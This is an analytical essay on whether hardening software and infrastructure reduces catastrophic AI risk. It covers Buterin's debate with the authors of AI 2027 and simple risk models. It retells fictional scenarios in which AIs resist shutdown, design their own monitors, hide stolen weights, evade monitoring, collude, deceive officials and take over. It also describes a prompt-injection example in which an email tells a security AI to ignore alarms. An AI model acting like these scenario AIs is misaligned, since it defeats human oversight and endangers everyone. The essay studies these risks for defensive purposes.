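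By September 2026 Vitalik Buterin was also arguing that if AI can prove the hardest theorems in mathematics, it can prove that a complicated program is secure (CoinGape, *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*). But a theorem is true before anyone proves it, whereas many programs are insecure and an AI would have to repair them first. Mathematicians also agree on what their theorems mean, but Buterin admits that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important.

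Wrong specifications and assumptions have already led to bugs in verified software. Researchers found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which spread their work over many computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or made them return wrong answers. The proofs were sound, but they relied on false assumptions about other software.

*Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, a Turkish news report, says Buterin expects the method to help most with messaging protocols, sandboxes and cryptography. It would help less with a user interface, where the specification may be as long as the code. This fits his May plan, which EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes as a verified core surrounded by less important, sandboxed parts. He now wants to verify entire programs, because a mistake outside the core can still endanger the whole system.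 If he is right, the core in the earlier plan was too small, and much more code must be verified.

Some attacks would succeed even against perfect software:

- **Faulty hardware.** In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changes cells next to them. The program can then alter data that a correct kernel would never let it touch. Buterin wants factories to build critical chips in ways that people can verify, but few people can check a finished chip today.
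- **Deceived or bribed staff.** An engineer who is allowed to open a valve can open it for a bribe. Requiring two people to approve dangerous actions makes this harder, though an attacker can try to fool both.
- **Compromised suppliers.** In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Somebody had spent more than two years helping the project and winning its maintainer's trust before adding it. Rust would not have stopped him, because he wasn't exploiting a mistake. A proof might have, but only if somebody independent of the project had written the specification and checked the exact version that users received.

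*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) goes further, arguing that absolute security is neither achievable nor affordable, so people should build systems that keep working under attack and recover quickly. This is probably right for a whole hospital or power company, with its thousands of employees and suppliers. Buterin's claim is more plausible for a single component that does one well-defined job, and he limits it to systems that people's lives depend on. The helicopter's designers combined the two views by relying on a verified kernel while expecting attackers to compromise the camera.

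The biggest problem with the claim is how long such changes take. Google needed six years to cut memory errors from 76% to 24% of Android's flaws, even though it controls the software and updates it constantly. Industrial equipment changes far more slowly. If plants replaced 5% of today's controllers each year with perfectly secure ones, half of the old ones would still be running after ten years. While old controllers remain in use, separate networks and relief valves can protect plants more than a better programming language can, because engineers can add these protections without replacing the controllers.

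## Does hardening still work against an AI more capable than its defenders?

A relief valve set to open at 9 bar will do so no matter who is attacking the plant, but most other defences work only if the defenders can roughly keep up with the attacker. A misaligned AI might one day be a far better hacker than any person or any AI on the defenders' side. Nobody can test hardening against such an AI yet, so people argue about it using imagined scenarios. The most detailed exchange began in July 2025, when Buterin responded to a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone.

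### How the AI takes over in the scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI could overtake people within a few years. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. The story has two endings, and Buterin discusses the one in which America races China and everyone dies.

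In the scenario "AI 2027", the leading American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Agent-4's training rewarded success more than honesty, and its goals include continuing to grow and avoiding shutdown. It doesn't try to escape from OpenBrain's computers because it has no reason to. OpenBrain has put it in charge of cyber security, since it is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese thieves.

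Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, and the takeover follows:

1. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then designs much of the system that monitors it.
2. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials. It could attempt a coup, but people might still manage to pull the plug, so it waits.
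3. In 2028 it convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and they let it into the armed forces. A misaligned Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. By the end of the year, new factories under AI management are producing a million robots a month.
4. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People think it serves both countries, but it serves the aims of the AIs that designed it.
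5. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

Chinese hackers steal an earlier model, which speeds up the race, but none of these five steps depends on breaking into a computer, because people give the AI its access. Perfectly secure software would therefore have prevented very little of the story. Kokotajlo and his colleagues add that the story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

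Hardening doesn't save people in the other ending either. In *AI 2027*'s summary of that ending, outside researchers join the project and the company switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. They catch the misalignment and build a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and officials.

### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the scenario by Kokotajlo's group gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors. He sets aside the questions of how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default, though he expects it later than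 2027 and says his arguments get stronger the longer it takes.

Buterin estimates how much such measures would reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A measles patient infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a measles outbreak would stop growing. The three factors are guesses, and an AI could design something worse than measles. Buterin also admits that filters and sensors don't protect against the mosquito-sized killer drones in the scenario.

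For such measures to save more than a few hobbyists, he says, three other things have to be true:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run the world's physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every other country's or city's defences and disable them immediately.
3. Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

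He is unsure whether control will be local, since governments might lazily buy everything from one supplier. On hacking, he relies on his belief that verified software will eventually favour defenders, a belief he still held in May 2026, according to EtherWorld. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have an AI that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the one trying to persuade them. Equipping everyone would take too long, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers whose decisions matter most.

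Hardening computers directly provides only the second of these, and the defence needs all three. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all three would hold only about 34% of the time. In practice they depend on one another. A city doesn't control its police drones if Consensus-1 can hack them, so secure computers also help with local control, though not if the city has willingly put Consensus-1 in charge of its drones.

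Buterin supports these defenses alongside alignment work, more openness at AI companies and slowing down superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, and notes that the technology for securing chips would also help countries check that others were complying. He opposes building one dominant AI and relying on it to be benevolent, because people would have no countermeasures if it wasn't.

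### Would a likely failure deter an AI?

Buterin argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position would be reluctant to attack if the attack would probably fail at least partly. He makes this weaker claim instead of predicting that people would win a war against a superintelligence.

A little arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and leaving things as they are is worth *s*. If *p* is the chance of success, the AI gains by attacking only if:

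*p* > *s*

An AI that expects to get 60% of what it wants by cooperating would attack only if its chance of success, *p*, were above 60%. One that expects OpenBrain to erase it next week has almost nothing to lose and might attack even if *p* were 5%. Defences that lower *p* from 90% to 50% would therefore stop the first AI but not the second. People need the threat of a shutdown to correct a misaligned AI, but that threat can also weaken deterrence.

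An AI can also wait until it is more likely to succeed. In *AI 2027*, deterrence works for a while because Agent-5 delays its coup for fear that people will shut it down. It uses the time to acquire robots and weapons and gain trust, until it no longer has that fear. The delay helps people only if they use it to discover the misalignment or to strengthen their defences faster than the AI gains power.

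Waiting hurts a misaligned AI's chances if a rival is catching up. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up scenario from early 2026 that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to shape, two misaligned AIs estimate their chance of taking over at 10%. An American AI that people can trust is about to overtake them, so their odds will get worse. They bargain instead, and end up with three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth. This is fiction, and its writer thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed. But it illustrates how deterrence could last if misaligned AIs can gain from a deal but not from waiting.

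### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied to Buterin's essay on the online forum LessWrong. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the clean strike in his scenario, and that a friendly superintelligence working with a technology company could foil any particular attack. His main objection is that there may be no friendly superintelligence. In his picture, the leading companies merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, so the only AIs capable of inventing Buterin's defences are misaligned. Those AIs would sabotage any defence that got in their way, and officials would have no trustworthy AI to check the leading AI's advice.

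Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection. He argued that AI would produce all the defences in Buterin's essay, and that the best AIs would be working together, so these AIs could fail to produce the crucial defences or produce poor versions. He also doubted the value of examining hacking, plague and persuasion one by one, as Buterin does, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of.

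Unforeseen attacks are hard to counter, but they weaken some defences more than others. A virus sensor is useless against an attack that involves no virus, while stored food, local electricity and hand-operated pumps help when supplies fail, whatever the cause. Buterin recommended this kind of resilience in a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, because he thought most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains. He asked whether every village could have its own solar power and grow more of its own food.

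Buterin also said in the interview that one area that favours attackers need not be fatal, because areas that favour defenders can compensate. A reader objected that good cyber defence does nothing to stop a biological weapon. The reader is right if the attacker can choose its method, since an AI that can kill everyone with a plague does not need to hack anything. Buterin's claim holds only for plans that must succeed in both kinds of area, such as a plague that would fail unless the AI also hacked the sensors that detect it.

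Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI might advance, doubted that an AI could withhold defences without being detected. OpenBrain could ask an early model for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that it was withholding ideas, and OpenBrain could train it to stop.

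Kokotajlo replied by comparing OpenBrain's AI to OpenAI. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, but they can't agree on whether its neglect of some reform is sinister or an ordinary difference of opinion. OpenBrain's staff would be in the same position with their AI, which could publicly fund every defensive project except those that would work. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison understated the staff's power. He suggested that OpenBrain has about as much influence over its AI as the American government and all of civil society combined would have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company united in distrusting its AI would be in a different situation, but he expected OpenBrain's leaders to trust theirs. Davidson agreed that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make this much effort.

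Davidson's test should work fairly well for hardening, because most of the useful ideas, such as separate networks, manual controls and memory-safe languages, are already public and an AI can't keep them secret. An AI could still do the work badly, for example by leaving a hidden flaw in a program it was translating into a memory-safe language, so people would have to check its work as well as the list of ideas.

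Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, raised a more practical doubt, though he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay. He wrote that people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead should explain why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19. The history of patching supports his doubt, since many of WannaCry's victims had gone two months without installing a free fix. Early access to Mythos is a partial exception, though it reached only a tiny share of the defenders who needed it.

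### Armies and alliances

Kokotajlo points out that even if France made its power grid and networks impossible to hack, it could still lose a war to Consensus-1, which by then commands a huge robot army built in America and China. He agrees that countermeasures like Buterin's might prevent an instant, total victory, but he doesn't think they would prevent defeat.

Buterin would presumably point to his condition about local control, since an AI that doesn't command most of the world's police and soldiers has a smaller army. Finnveden doubted that local police could match a national military but thought a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that no single system commanded everything. Kokotajlo expected that the US wouldn't do this, because splitting the work among companies would slow it down in the race with China, its leaders would already trust OpenBrain's AI, and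 that AI would be lobbying them for the whole job.

Several military AIs would be safer than one only if they didn't collude. Finnveden's larger worry was that they might all be misaligned and work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead, since it would take only one to expose the rest. People could offer it a reward through laws and courts that they mean to uphold. The other AIs' promises would be less credible because they would be planning to lie and break the law. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win.

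Finnveden favoured offering such deals but didn't expect them to work reliably. He thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of the future's resources, and that once AIs passed some level of ability, people couldn't judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson replied that a small share might be enough for an AI that has little use for more. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought no such deal could be real, because people couldn't enforce it and the superintelligence would betray them once it no longer needed them.

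Hardening could help this bargaining by making people's promises of future payment more credible. An AI has little reason to trust such a promise from people who may soon lose control of what they promised, but it has more reason if their banks, courts and power stations are hard to seize. This could matter while AIs are only moderately stronger than people, though it would matter much less if any one AI could take everything by force.

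### Armouring the sheep

Buterin wants more defences that protect potential targets ("armor the sheep") and fewer that seek out attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). A system that watches everyone and strikes at threats needs great power, and a strong AI could take it over and use it to attack. Hardening the targets doesn't create this danger.

This was one of the few policies on Buterin's list that Kokotajlo disagreed with. He noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because dressing everyone in body armour isn't practical. He would decide case by case. With superintelligence, he would focus on keeping the strongest AIs aligned, and could perhaps tolerate misalignment in weaker ones.

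Software is easier to protect than people are, since a developer can write a safer program once and copy it to a million machines for almost nothing, though installing it in old equipment is expensive. Some defences that look like passive protection are closer to hunting down attackers. For example, an AI that patrols a company's network for intruders must be able to read almost everything on it and act against whatever it finds.

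### AI defenders as trusted insiders

To stop an attack in seconds, a hospital's security AI must be able to read network traffic, inspect every computer, and disconnect machines or lock accounts without waiting for human approval. Anyone who controls the AI has the same powers. CrowdStrike's software had this kind of deep access, which is why its faulty update could crash so many computers in 2024. A hostile AI with the same access could cause such a failure on purpose and choose when it happened.

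An attacker could take control of an AI used for defence. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a blog post, points out that an AI placed inside the defences becomes part of the attack surface. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read. For example, an email or a line in a log file might tell it that a certain machine is running an approved test and that it should ignore any alarms from there. The post also notes that the attacker may instead corrupt the documents the AI consults or trick it into misusing its tools. Defenders still need the AI, because large companies generate far more alerts than people can read.

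The other danger is that the defender is itself misaligned. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a scenario in which this defeats good security at two companies. Agent-4 helps to protect OpenBrain's computers and expects the company to shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the evidence, so OpenBrain never learns of the theft. At the Chinese company, a misaligned AI called Deep-1 also handles security. It evades the monitoring, secretly talks to the stolen copy of Agent-4 and forms an alliance with it.

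A treacherous defender is hard to catch because honest security work looks so much like an attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need agents that exploit flaws in the defenders' own systems, to predict which flaws real attackers will use. If so, the best defensive agents will also be skilled attackers. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, explains that defenders routinely inspect malware, reproduce exploits and reconstruct hostile commands. This work often differs from an attack in who gives the command, which system they control and what authority they have. A log showing that an AI broke into a payroll server therefore doesn't show whether it was testing the server or stealing from it.

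OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the world will need "powerful, aligned AI for defense", both to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue agents in real time, but that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he is right, part of hardening depends on alignment. Hardening is meant to protect infrastructure if alignment fails, but a hospital defended by an AI loses that protection if the AI's developer is the one that failed at alignment.

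Some uses of AI carry much less of this risk. An AI that translates an old program into Rust, or proves that a new one is correct, can work on a copy, without access to the hospital's live systems. People and proof checkers can examine the result before anyone installs it, and the AI needs no access afterwards. An AI that fights intruders in real time needs continuing access. A hospital can limit the damage this AI could do by letting it read widely but requiring a person's approval to disconnect more than a few machines an hour, though an attack might spread faster than that.

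Ruthenis also doubts tools that people can check mathematically. He argues, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, that a superintelligence would design them to exploit mistakes in the proof checker or misunderstandings by the people reading the proof. He may be right about an AI that far ahead. If the AI is only somewhat better than people, a small proof checker that many experts have examined should be very hard to fool, and the specification is probably the weaker point.

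### A weaker, stronger or trusted attacker

Hardening is most reliable against **an AI weaker than the best defensive AI**, provided the defenders' own AI is trustworthy. Such an attacker could be a criminal using an open-weight model several months behind the frontier, or a misaligned AI that escaped from a company and cannot improve itself, once defenders have something better. Defenders can use a stronger model to find and fix the flaws the attacker would have found, so the main obstacles are the slow human ones, such as a utility that never installs the patch.

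Patching protects much less against an attacker whose AI is a generation ahead of the defenders', as the gap between Opus 4.6's and Mythos's results on Firefox suggests. Isolation, small verified cores, relief valves and clean backups keep more of their value, because they don't require defenders to know about the particular flaw.

Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs could not overcome even a six-month lead. Davidson replied that a takeover and the defences against it would both involve years of physical construction, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. If each side needs three years to build what it wants, defenders who start six months late will have done five-sixths of their work when the attacker finishes. The argument is good for air filters and armies but much weaker for computers, because a break-in can take an afternoon and leave no time to catch up. Defenders have to harden computers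 beforehand.

The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's progress in algorithms is 10 times the normal rate by June 2027 and 50 times by September. At a constant pace, a lead would be worth this much:

| Speed of progress in algorithms | A three-month lead in normal research time | A six-month lead in normal research time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 6 months |
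| 10 times normal | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 50 times normal | 12.5 years | 25 years |

These figures exaggerate the gap, because Kokotajlo's group expects each approach to reach its limits, and computing power doesn't grow at the same rate as ideas. But an AI that is slightly ahead in spring could be far ahead by autumn, before a hospital has finished replacing its old software.

**An AI far ahead, or one that people already trust.** An AI far ahead of its defenders might exploit flaws in chips or people that nobody else knows about. Physical limits would still block particular harms. A data diode lets data through in only one direction, however clever the attacker is, though an AI with robots or human helpers could unplug it. The most isolated systems would probably hold out longest. In the 2026 scenario, which is only its writer's guess, Agent-4 hides back doors in any military software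 it can reach, but neither it nor its ally manages to compromise any country's nuclear command systems.

An AI that people trust can do harm without any hacking skill. Early in the same scenario, a hospital network asks an AI called Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medicine. To make the software faster, the AI removes a rarely used safety check, and four patients die of overdoses. A dispenser that physically couldn't release more than a safe dose might have saved them, as might a second, independent check on each dose. A stronger password would not have, because the hospital network had asked the AI to change the software.

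Against either of these attackers, hardening may help most at an earlier stage, by making it harder for an AI to get that far. Before Agent-4 exists, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into other companies' AI servers, copy itself there and hide, which secure servers would prevent. If OpenBrain itself had been secure, China could not have stolen Agent-2, and OpenBrain would have had a longer lead and one less reason to hurry.

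### Where the two sides part

Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree more about how many developers will stay near the frontier than about computer security. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of one another while AI was speeding up its own development, and if at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months, so a company that did this work would fall too far behind just when its AI was most needed.

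Buterin proposes spreading the technology more widely so that nobody gets far ahead. Kokotajlo also worries about a single dominant AI and agrees that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier on this view, but he prefers international regulation of the strongest systems. Davidson thinks Buterin's argument is a reason to oppose merging everything into one national project, because a single careful developer could still make a difference if projects stayed separate. Criminals can also use open models, so spreading AI strengthens the defenders' rivals as well as their allies.

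More developers help only if their failures are independent. Suppose each has a 20% chance of building a trustworthy AI. If there are five developers and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they all use the same methods and therefore succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20%. Demski expects something close to the second case, because even hundreds of companies would be training AI with similar methods on similar data. People would also have to recognise which AI is trustworthy. In the 2026 scenario, the government sets an aligned AI and a misaligned one to test each other, and the misaligned one is clever enough to leave human experts unsure about both.

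That scenario comes closest to showing what would happen if Buterin got what he wants on this point. Three American companies start 2027 only a month apart in AI development, and one of them builds a trustworthy AI. People survive and keep the Earth, along with a quarter of the rest of the universe. The number of companies doesn't fully explain this outcome, because the scenario's writer also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent than in the original. Hardened power grids play little part. The treaty that ends the crisis works partly because people had already invested in ways to verify what computer chips are doing, which is close to what Buterin recommended.

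Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, with a page on the defences people start building now and a few more on how those defences stop the misaligned AIs. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the trustworthy analysers, because nobody would have the skill until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining whoever tried. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, by the forum member shanzson, took up the challenge with a scenario inspired by Buterin's arguments.

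The two men agree that defenders would do better with more time. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo describes a "Plan A" whose first principle is to buy time, in which an American president makes a deal with China to slow AI development. More time could make a large difference for old infrastructure. If plants replace 5% of their controllers each year, 85% of today's controllers would still be in place after a three-year transition to superintelligence, compared with half after ten years.

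## How much does hardening lower the chance of catastrophe, compared with making AI less dangerous?

No published estimate appears to answer this question. Experts have estimated the chance of various AI catastrophes, and researchers have built detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but none of this work calculates how much hardening would reduce the danger.

### What surveys and risk models measure

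*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. They put the chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For misaligned AI, the estimates were about 17% and 9%.

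Both fell by a little under half, but the survey can't show that defending against misuse and preventing misalignment are equally promising. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined patched power stations while another imagined strict limits on what AI companies release. The first category also includes biological weapons. A cyberattack could count as a catastrophe without killing anybody, because the $100 billion threshold is only about seven times the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya.

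The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much higher threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert, surveyed in May and June 2026, gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress, but not on the state of the world's defences.

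A study of biological risk shows what a more useful estimate might look like. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of made-to-order genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures cut the estimated risk by about two-thirds. But the forecast doesn't separate the effect of protecting the models, which makes AI less dangerous, from the effect of screening, which is a form of hardening.

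Models of cyber risk could help estimate how much hardening reduces expected damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, covering attacks such as ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each combines the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. AI available in 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine, and no single factor explained the increase. Hardening would lower the chance of success and the damage, so a researcher could enter values for a hardened system and compare the results.

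Murray and colleagues didn't do this, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, and language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the other eight. The result is also a figure for yearly economic damage, which doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

Other work stops at a similar point. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a developer might argue that its model is safe enough to release, explains that hardening infrastructure lowers either an attacker's chance of success or the resulting harm. Anyone with an estimate of that reduction could calculate the effect on the total risk. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) models cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which link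 the probabilities of events that affect one another, and uses phishing as its case study. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six kinds of catastrophe step by step but doesn't assign probabilities to the steps.

Researchers know how to do the calculation but lack the inputs. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to assess how well Australia would withstand AI risks. They found no cyber security index with useful detail, and without an agreed standard they couldn't tell whether the country's defences were adequate.

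In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared spending on AI safety with spending on preparations to keep people alive after a widespread loss of electricity. They were between 50% and 88% confident that about $40 million would do more good if spent on these preparations. They still thought that AI safety was more important and should receive more money in total, but the first few million dollars in a neglected field can buy the cheapest improvements. The study is about surviving a blackout rather than preventing break-ins, and one of its two models relied partly on a poll of people at an effective altruism conference.

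### A model for comparing the two

Without better inputs, we can only try invented numbers and see which ones matter. Suppose that:

- *h* is the chance that a dangerous AI, or a person using one, attempts a catastrophe;
- *c* is the share of attempts that need hacking;
- *v* is the chance that an attempt of this kind succeeds;
- *u* is the chance that any other attempt succeeds.

The risk is then:

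risk = *h* × [*c* × *v* + (1 − *c*) × *u*]

Here *h* plays the part of the hazard in the risk equation, while *v* and *u* combine the other factors. Alignment lowers *h*, and so do safeguards against misuse and decisions not to build a dangerous model. Hardening lowers *v*. If *h* is 20% and the other three are 50%, the risk is 10%, and it changes like this:

| Change | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
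| None | 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.25) | 10% |
| Halve *h* | 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.25) | 5% |
| Halve *v* | 0.2 × (0.125 + 0.25) | 7.5% |
| Halve *v*, but half of the newly blocked attackers try another route | 0.2 × (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.031) | 8.1% |
| Halve both *h* and *v* | 0.1 × (0.125 + 0.25) | 3.75% |
| Make hacking impossible | 0.2 × (0 + 0.25) | 5% |

Halving *h* lowers the chance of catastrophe twice as much as halving *v*, because it also reduces the attempts that need no hacking. If every attempt needed hacking, both would lower the chance equally.

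We can also work out when hardening is the better use of a given sum of money. Say the money could cut *h* by a proportion *x*, or *v* by a proportion *y*. Cutting *h* by *x* lowers the whole risk by *x*. Cutting *v* by *y* affects only the part of the risk that comes from hacking, and that part is:

*s* = *c* × *v* ÷ [*c* × *v* + (1 − *c*) × *u*]

Hardening therefore lowers the whole risk by *s* × *y*, and it wins if:

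*s* × *y* > *x*

If hacking accounts for half of the risk and the money would cut *v* by 40%, hardening lowers the risk by 20%. Alignment work is better if the same money would cut *h* by more than 20%.

*s* is a share of the risk, not of the attempts. If half of all attempts need hacking but those succeed four times as often as the rest, *s* is 80%. Blocked attackers may also switch to another route, and if a proportion *t* of them do, the left side shrinks to *s* × *y* × (1 − *t* × *u*).

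In the last row of the table, even perfectly secure computers leave half of the risk, because that half never depended on hacking. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure safety in "nines". A 90% chance of avoiding disaster is one nine, 99% is two, and each extra nine makes disaster ten times less likely. They argue that no number of nines is enough for an existential risk, so people should keep adding them. In this example, hardening alone can't add even one nine. Reducing *h* from 20% to 2% would add one, though that may be far harder to do.

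The model also assumes a single attempt, which is more realistic for a misaligned AI than for criminals. If ten groups each make one attempt that requires hacking and has a 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Halving each attempt's chance of success lowers that figure to 74%, and halving the number of groups lowers it to 76%. When many people can try, neither hardening nor making AI less dangerous is enough unless it is very thorough.

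### How the answer differs between misuse and misalignment

Hardening works differently against a person using AI, a moderately capable misaligned AI, and a misaligned AI far more capable than its defenders. The numbers below are guesses that roughly fit the evidence on each. The last column is also the break-even point. If the same money would cut *h* by more than this when spent on making the AI itself less dangerous, it is better spent there.

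| Case | *c* | *v* | *u* | Share of risk from hacking (*s*) | Cut in *v* from hardening | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse that does $100 billion of damage | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Misuse that kills millions | 30% | 10% | 20% | 18% | 40% | 7% |
| Moderately capable misaligned AI | 70% | 30% | 20% | 78% | 30% | 23% |
| Far superior misaligned AI | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

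How much hardening lowers the chance of catastrophe from misuse depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Cyberattacks can plausibly do $100 billion of damage, but a pathogen is a more direct way to kill millions of people. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly concludes that AI capable of helping less skilled attackers do $100 billion of damage by attacking the grid would probably pose worse dangers in other fields.

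There is some historical evidence that hardening can make an attack too difficult for most people. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* charts major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023. Better security has made these attacks much harder, and the recent ones came from states. But GovAI expects that if AI lowered the skill required, many people would use it to launch worms, so the improvement may not last.

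Misuse is also where *h* is hardest to cut. A developer can train its own model to refuse criminals, but this doesn't affect other developers' open-weight models, and a criminal needs only one model that will help. If further safeguards would just send attackers to a different model, hardening could be the better use of money even where it removes only 7% of the risk.

A moderately capable misaligned AI probably depends on hacking more than a terrorist does, since it has no body, laboratory or bank account. Hendrycks's companion post calls cyberattacks one of the fastest and most powerful ways for a superintelligence to influence the world. A moderately capable AI would have even fewer alternatives than a superintelligence, and defenders could still find many of the flaws it would use. Hardening therefore looks most useful against this kind of AI, at least among the cases that involve misalignment.

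Hardening looks very poor against a far superior AI, and the 1.5% cut is probably an overestimate. If the AI always tried another plan after a failed hack, and 90% of those plans would work, hardening would lose nine-tenths of its benefit, leaving a cut of about 0.15%. Almost any progress in preventing such an AI from existing, or from wanting to attack, would help more.

In this model, uncertainty about alignment does not by itself make hardening more valuable. Risk is proportional to *h*, so hardening that halves *v* removes as much risk when *h* is certainly 20% as when it is equally likely to be 0% or 40%. People often recommend hardening as a hedge because it should help if alignment fails, but its value as a hedge depends on how much it lowers *v* in those cases. An AI that has got past its developers' checks is likely to be one of the more capable ones, so hardening may be least effective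 when alignment has failed.

### Resilience first, prevention only, or both

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about it. They also think developers can do little about misuse from inside the model, because the same request can be harmless or harmful. A model can't determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the email will be used for a sales campaign or a fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links. They also worry that confining AI to a few companies would leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards.

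This argument is strong for ordinary crime, but its assumption that society will have time to adapt is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because organisations are cautious and take years to change how they work. Hospitals and water utilities install defences slowly for the same reasons, but criminals can try a new tool without waiting for approval.

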